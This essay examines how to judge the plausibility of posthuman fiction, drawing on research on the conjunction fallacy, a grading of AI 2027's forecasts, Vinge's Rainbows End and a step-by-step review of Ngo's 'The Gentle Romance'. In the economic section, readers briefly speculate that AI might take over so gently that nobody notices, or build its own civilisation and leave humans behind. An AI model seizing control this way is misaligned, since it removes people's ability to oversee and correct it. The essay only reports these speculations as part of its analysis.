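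Readers can judge a story about becoming posthuman by asking four questions about each step: whether the machines would work, whether anyone would pay for them, whether governments and other powerful groups would allow them, and whether people like the characters would act as the characters do. A single bad answer makes the story a poor forecast, even if the rest is good.

### Why detail persuades

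In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since the suspension happens whenever both do. But the forecasters' average estimate was more than three times as high for both events together. The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with one about a flood that the researchers put to 245 students.

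| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are to happen together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second.

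No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because neither group saw the other's question. Reading about Poland may have reminded people of a way for relations to break down that they would otherwise have missed. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the group that gave it had overlooked a possibility rather than made a logical error. But people also make the mistake when they can see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

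Small changes to the question made the error much less common. When students estimated percentages of the men surveyed, 65% made the error. This fell to 31% when they first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A reader can judge a novel's plausibility in the same way, by imagining 100 futures that start from today, estimating in how many of them people have memory implants, and then estimating in how many of those futures people also give up their bodies.

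Ngo says a friend left about 50 comments on a draft of "The Gentle Romance", writing "like what?" wherever it was vague. Ngo spent about a year making most of those passages concrete. This made the story better, but a more specific future is always less likely to come true exactly as written. Yudkowsky warns in *Burdensome Details* that detail can still make a future seem more plausible, which futurists can exploit by "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

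In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects to using stories as evidence at all. A forecaster can spread their confidence over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one, and can't write that the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Novelists also choose what is exciting. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, because nobody would enjoy watching it, even though extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

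Yudkowsky thinks people often treat a film like a historical case, even though they seldom believe it is a prophecy. Viewers of *Star Trek*, for example, may expect anyone with a brain implant to be like the Borg, a cold and menacing species with machines in their bodies. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. When someone cited a Vernor Vinge character to show that brain interfaces wouldn't make people much more intelligent, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that the character was fictional, so the state of his hardware proved nothing. For the same reason, the happiness of Ngo's protagonist is no evidence that a neural lace would make anyone happy.

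### Seven steps and many routes

Ngo's story has about seven large steps: the assistant, the meta-self, the brain scanner, the partial copies, the neural lace, life without a body, and the merging of minds. If each has a 70% chance of happening roughly as he describes, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all seven is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. It would be 48% at 90% per step, and less than 1% at 50%.

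This arithmetic is easy to abuse. A sceptic could split each step in two, give all fourteen parts a 70% chance and get 0.7% overall. But if a step has a 70% chance, its two parts should have about an 84% chance each. It is also easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Merging two minds looks very unlikely today, but it would look much less so if millions of people already had neural laces and had given up their bodies.

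A more important reply is that an outcome can come about in several ways. People could come to live as uploads without every part of Ngo's story coming true, because surgeons might replace brains gradually, or technicians might scan brains preserved at death. If there are five independent routes, each with the same 8.2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.082)⁵, or about 35%.

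The routes probably aren't independent, however. Suppose all five require technicians to capture what makes one person's brain different from another's, and that this has a 20% chance of ever being possible. If each route still has an 8% chance overall, its other steps must together have a 41% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.59⁵), or about 19%, and adding more routes with the same requirement could not raise it above 20%.

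Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make people overrate a chain of likely steps compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader who has just finished "The Gentle Romance" may therefore overestimate how likely its path is and underestimate the other ways of becoming an upload.

### Minds cleverer than the author

The later steps have a further problem, which Vinge met early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee who gains human-level intelligence through surgery and a link to a database. When Vinge suggested a sequel about a human with the same kind of upgrade, his editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge later proposed the idea of the Singularity, after which humanity would be unrecognisable, according to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*.

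An author can fake some kinds of intelligence in a character. The character can solve in a second a puzzle that took the author a month, and can know things the author had to look up. This makes the character faster and more knowledgeable, but it doesn't give the character better ideas than the author's. An author can also describe what a superior mind achieves without saying how. A poor chess player can safely predict that a strong program will win, but if they could predict each of its moves, they would play as well as it does.

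Ngo mostly describes achievements. The protagonist's children find theorems obvious that the best human mathematicians struggled with, and they soon move to places that their parent can't understand, so Ngo doesn't have to describe those places. He is less successful when he shows the hivemind thinking. It faces the hardest decision in its history, and its members weigh the excitement of exploring against the peace of staying put, as a couple might when one of them gets a job offer abroad. A human author would have written the scene this way whether or not posthumans would still have such debates, so readers can learn very little about posthumans from the resemblance to human life in the later parts of such stories.

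### One assumption, or a dated scenario

Hanson limits the number of guesses in *The Age of Em* by assuming one new technology, cheap brain emulation, and then applying standard theories from economics and other fields. An economist who rejects one of his conclusions, such as that wages fall close to the cost of running an emulation, can look for the faulty step. Because his forecast is conditional, it would be useless but not wrong if nobody ever emulated a brain. He also assumes that emulations arrive before other AI that can do most human work. This now looks unlikely, because AI already does a great deal of skilled work and researchers still can't convincingly emulate a worm. Standard economics also comes from studying humans, who can't copy themselves, so it may not apply to emulations.

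A scenario with dates can be wrong in more ways. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and builds superhuman AI, and they give the story two endings. Their stated aim was "predictive accuracy". They wrote a few months of events at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

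They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were later. For example, if the chance is 20% in 2027 and 10% in each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until 2030. A scenario based on the most likely year will therefore usually have human-level AI arrive before its author's median date.

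Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the scenario "undeniably vivid" and says that parts of it remind him of a thriller. Tversky and Kahneman's results are a reason to discount that vividness, but the scenario's dates and numbers also let people check it. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its first claims in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They and their colleagues graded more in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

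| Claim in "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
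| AI takes over much of coding by early 2026 | Broadly right |
| China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable trends were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%, so a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 16 in reality. In August the range was 70% to 90%.

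Authors may be generous when they grade themselves, but more sceptical forecasters also moved towards their view. FutureSearch had expected AI to outperform the best programmers only in 2032, and a year later its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) changed this to 2031. One reason was that Anthropic's model Mythos had become very good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, as OpenBrain's model does in *AI 2027*, and that Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations.

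In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario by this measure. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so its estimate is uncertain.

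So far, "AI 2027" has been more accurate about the order of events than about their dates, and more accurate about technology than about China. Its most dramatic claims, about what superhuman AI does once it exists, aren't due yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had set themselves "an impossible task" in making those claims.

### A novel set in 2025

Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in San Diego in about 2025, so readers can now compare it with the real year. It isn't quite a forecast, because Vinge also needed a plot about spies and a way to control minds. Its hero is a poet who recovers from Alzheimer's disease and has to learn to live in a world he doesn't recognise.

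*A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) credits Vinge with predicting widespread wireless broadband and small payments like those on Uber. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) was impressed by the delivery drones in Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* and pointed out that Vinge was writing before the first iPhone. Metavert's *Rainbows End* describes the novel's main idea, augmented reality that replaces phones, laptops and televisions. People see it through contact lenses and control it with sensors in their clothes. The scores below give one point for a claim that had come true by the end of 2025 and half a point for one that had come partly true.

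| Claim about 2025 | In reality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast wireless internet almost everywhere people live | Yes, in most rich countries | 1 |
| Small payments for small services arranged online | Yes | 1 |
| Software that searches old books and reports what is relevant | Yes, with some errors | 1 |
| Delivery drones | In some places, but vans carry nearly everything | ½ |
| Cars that drive themselves | Taxis in some cities | ½ |
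| Contact lenses that display images | Only as prototypes | 0 |
| Clothes with built-in computers as everyday wear | No | 0 |
| Augmented reality instead of phones and laptops | No | 0 |
| Recovery from Alzheimer's disease | No, though some drugs slow it slightly | 0 |

Vinge gets four points out of nine. Someone who chose other claims would get a different total, and an admirer who remembered only the successes could make his predictions look more accurate than they were. Some successes were easier to predict than others, since wireless internet was already spreading in 2006. The claim about books was harder, since nine years after the novel came out, Lemire could say in his post only that AI might "maybe" do this one day.

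Vinge did well on networks and software but was too optimistic about wearable devices and repairing the brain. Ngo's story starts with software and ends with brains, so if the same pattern holds, his early steps should arrive roughly when he expects and the later ones should be late. Vinge's novel also missed how much time people in 2025 would spend looking at phones, and nothing in its characters' daily lives plays quite the part that chatbots had by then.

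### "The Gentle Romance" step by step

| Step | Would it work? | Who would pay? | Who might object? | Would people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in glasses | Yes | Ordinary users | Bystanders who don't want to be filmed | Yes |
| Meta-self | Roughly, for some tasks | Users and employers | Anyone who needs a person to hold responsible | Yes, if it saves effort |
| Scanner that reads thoughts | Not in this detail | Users, and firms that want the data | Privacy regulators | Some would |
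| Copies of parts of the mind | Not yet | Firms, unless ordinary AI is cheaper | People who think the copies could suffer | Perhaps, with the man's doubts |
| Neural lace | Nobody knows how to write a memory | Rich users at first | Medical regulators | A few, after long thought |
| Life without a body | Unknown | Unclear | Courts, which would have to decide who has died | Far fewer than in the story |
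| Merged minds and hiveminds | Unknown | Unclear | Anyone counting votes or dividing property | Unknown |

The first two steps of the story are good technical forecasts. Ngo published it in January 2025, and the programmer in it leaves most of the coding to AI, as many real programmers now do. The headset is less plausible, and the neural lace even less so, since no one can build either today.

The technologies may also arrive in a different order than in the story. Ngo's protagonist still has a job when he starts running copies of parts of his mind. But Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, whereas Schons doesn't expect an emulation of any human until the late 2040s. If AI soon outperforms human experts, it might invent the neural lace much earlier than Schons expects, but it would have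 taken over the protagonist's work first.

**Economic.** Once AI becomes better at coding than the protagonist, he spends most of his time asking users what they need. One reader wondered how he keeps this job, since the AIs in the story are good at understanding people. Customers might prefer to talk to a human, or a law might require it, but Ngo doesn't say. Another reader thought that anyone greedy enough would hire out such tools as labour. One person could then do the work of a hundred, and the protagonist would lose his job.

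The same difficulty arises after the merger, when ze spends "subjective lifetimes" on games and stories. If Hanson is right about selection, minds that spend their time this way would be outcompeted by minds that work, unless something protected them.

In Ngo's story, billions of people keep their bodies, and nobody seems to want their land or electricity. A legal or political arrangement must be protecting them, but Ngo leaves it out. The first reader also asked where the AIs had gone by the end. They appear after the wedding, but only to make entertainment, although they had earlier surpassed humans at difficult work. A third reader expected AI to build its own civilisation and leave humans behind unless someone slowed or limited its development.

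The reader who worried about hired-out tools concluded that either people in the story had learned to make AI do what they intend and to get along with each other, or AI had taken over so gently that nobody noticed. Either is possible, but each adds a large unstated step to the story's seven steps.

The early chapters are psychologically convincing. People find it easier to confide in software than in other people, and it's believable that a man who hears his own harsh words in another voice would start to speak to himself more kindly. One reader who had studied psychology thought much of this help would require AI with unlimited patience, but not with more emotional intelligence than a person. The later chapters are less convincing because almost nothing goes wrong. Nobody in the man's circle regrets a merger or can't get out of one. One reader predicted that some hiveminds would die within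 milliseconds, when a destructive idea spread through them like a virus.

Readers' overall verdicts differ widely. One called the story "thoroughly implausible in its optimism", both in its details and as a whole. In Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly praised the collection for "technically plausible scenarios" that Ngo follows many levels deep in consistent worlds. Kelly was writing about the technology in 22 stories, while the critic objected to how well everything turns out in one, so the two verdicts don't flatly contradict each other. The collection includes stories with more careful engineering, such as "Tinker", in which an AI develops computer chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* says the numbers in such stories add up. In the title story, though, "technically plausible" describes the glasses much better than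 the neural lace.

The reader who most firmly defended the characters' survival found the story plausible and coherent, but he thought worse futures were more likely, including one in which the same events quietly hollow people out.

### A poor forecast as a test of values

Ngo didn't write the story as a forecast. He has said that he usually starts writing without a plot, though Stiegler's story had given him a rough idea of where to take this one. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* likewise calls the collection "not a book of literal predictions".

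A story can be useful even if it never comes true. Hardly anyone expects to build a teletransporter, but philosophers have learned from it because it helps them think about what people would want if it existed. "The Gentle Romance" can help readers think in the same way about the steps between a pair of glasses and a hivemind. Its optimism helps because it removes the dangers that would otherwise dominate a reader's judgement. The machines work, nobody forces the man to use them, and he is happy at the end. Anyone who is still horrified by the hospital scene must object to something other than the risk of failure.

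Readers objected to different things. One would be halfway comfortable with the early steps only if the software ran offline under the user's control, and perhaps not even then. This is an objection to the company behind the assistant, and it would disappear if the man owned the machine. Another was appalled that the man gets help only from technology and never from a community, which owning the machine would not fix. A third was troubled by any being that makes humans redundant, however kind it is.

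The test is more precise if the reader changes one detail at a time. For example, they could suppose that the assistant's maker earned money from every conversation, or that Elena had refused to give up her body. If the change would alter their opinion of the ending, they have found something they care about. They could also imagine that the man says he is happy but his old friends disagree. This version is useful because Ngo can declare that his character is content, but a real person couldn't be sure of that in advance.

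What readers learn this way doesn't depend on Ngo's seven steps. A reader who discovers that she can't bear a machine listening to her half-formed thoughts has a reason to refuse any thought-reading headset, even if no one ever builds a neural lace.
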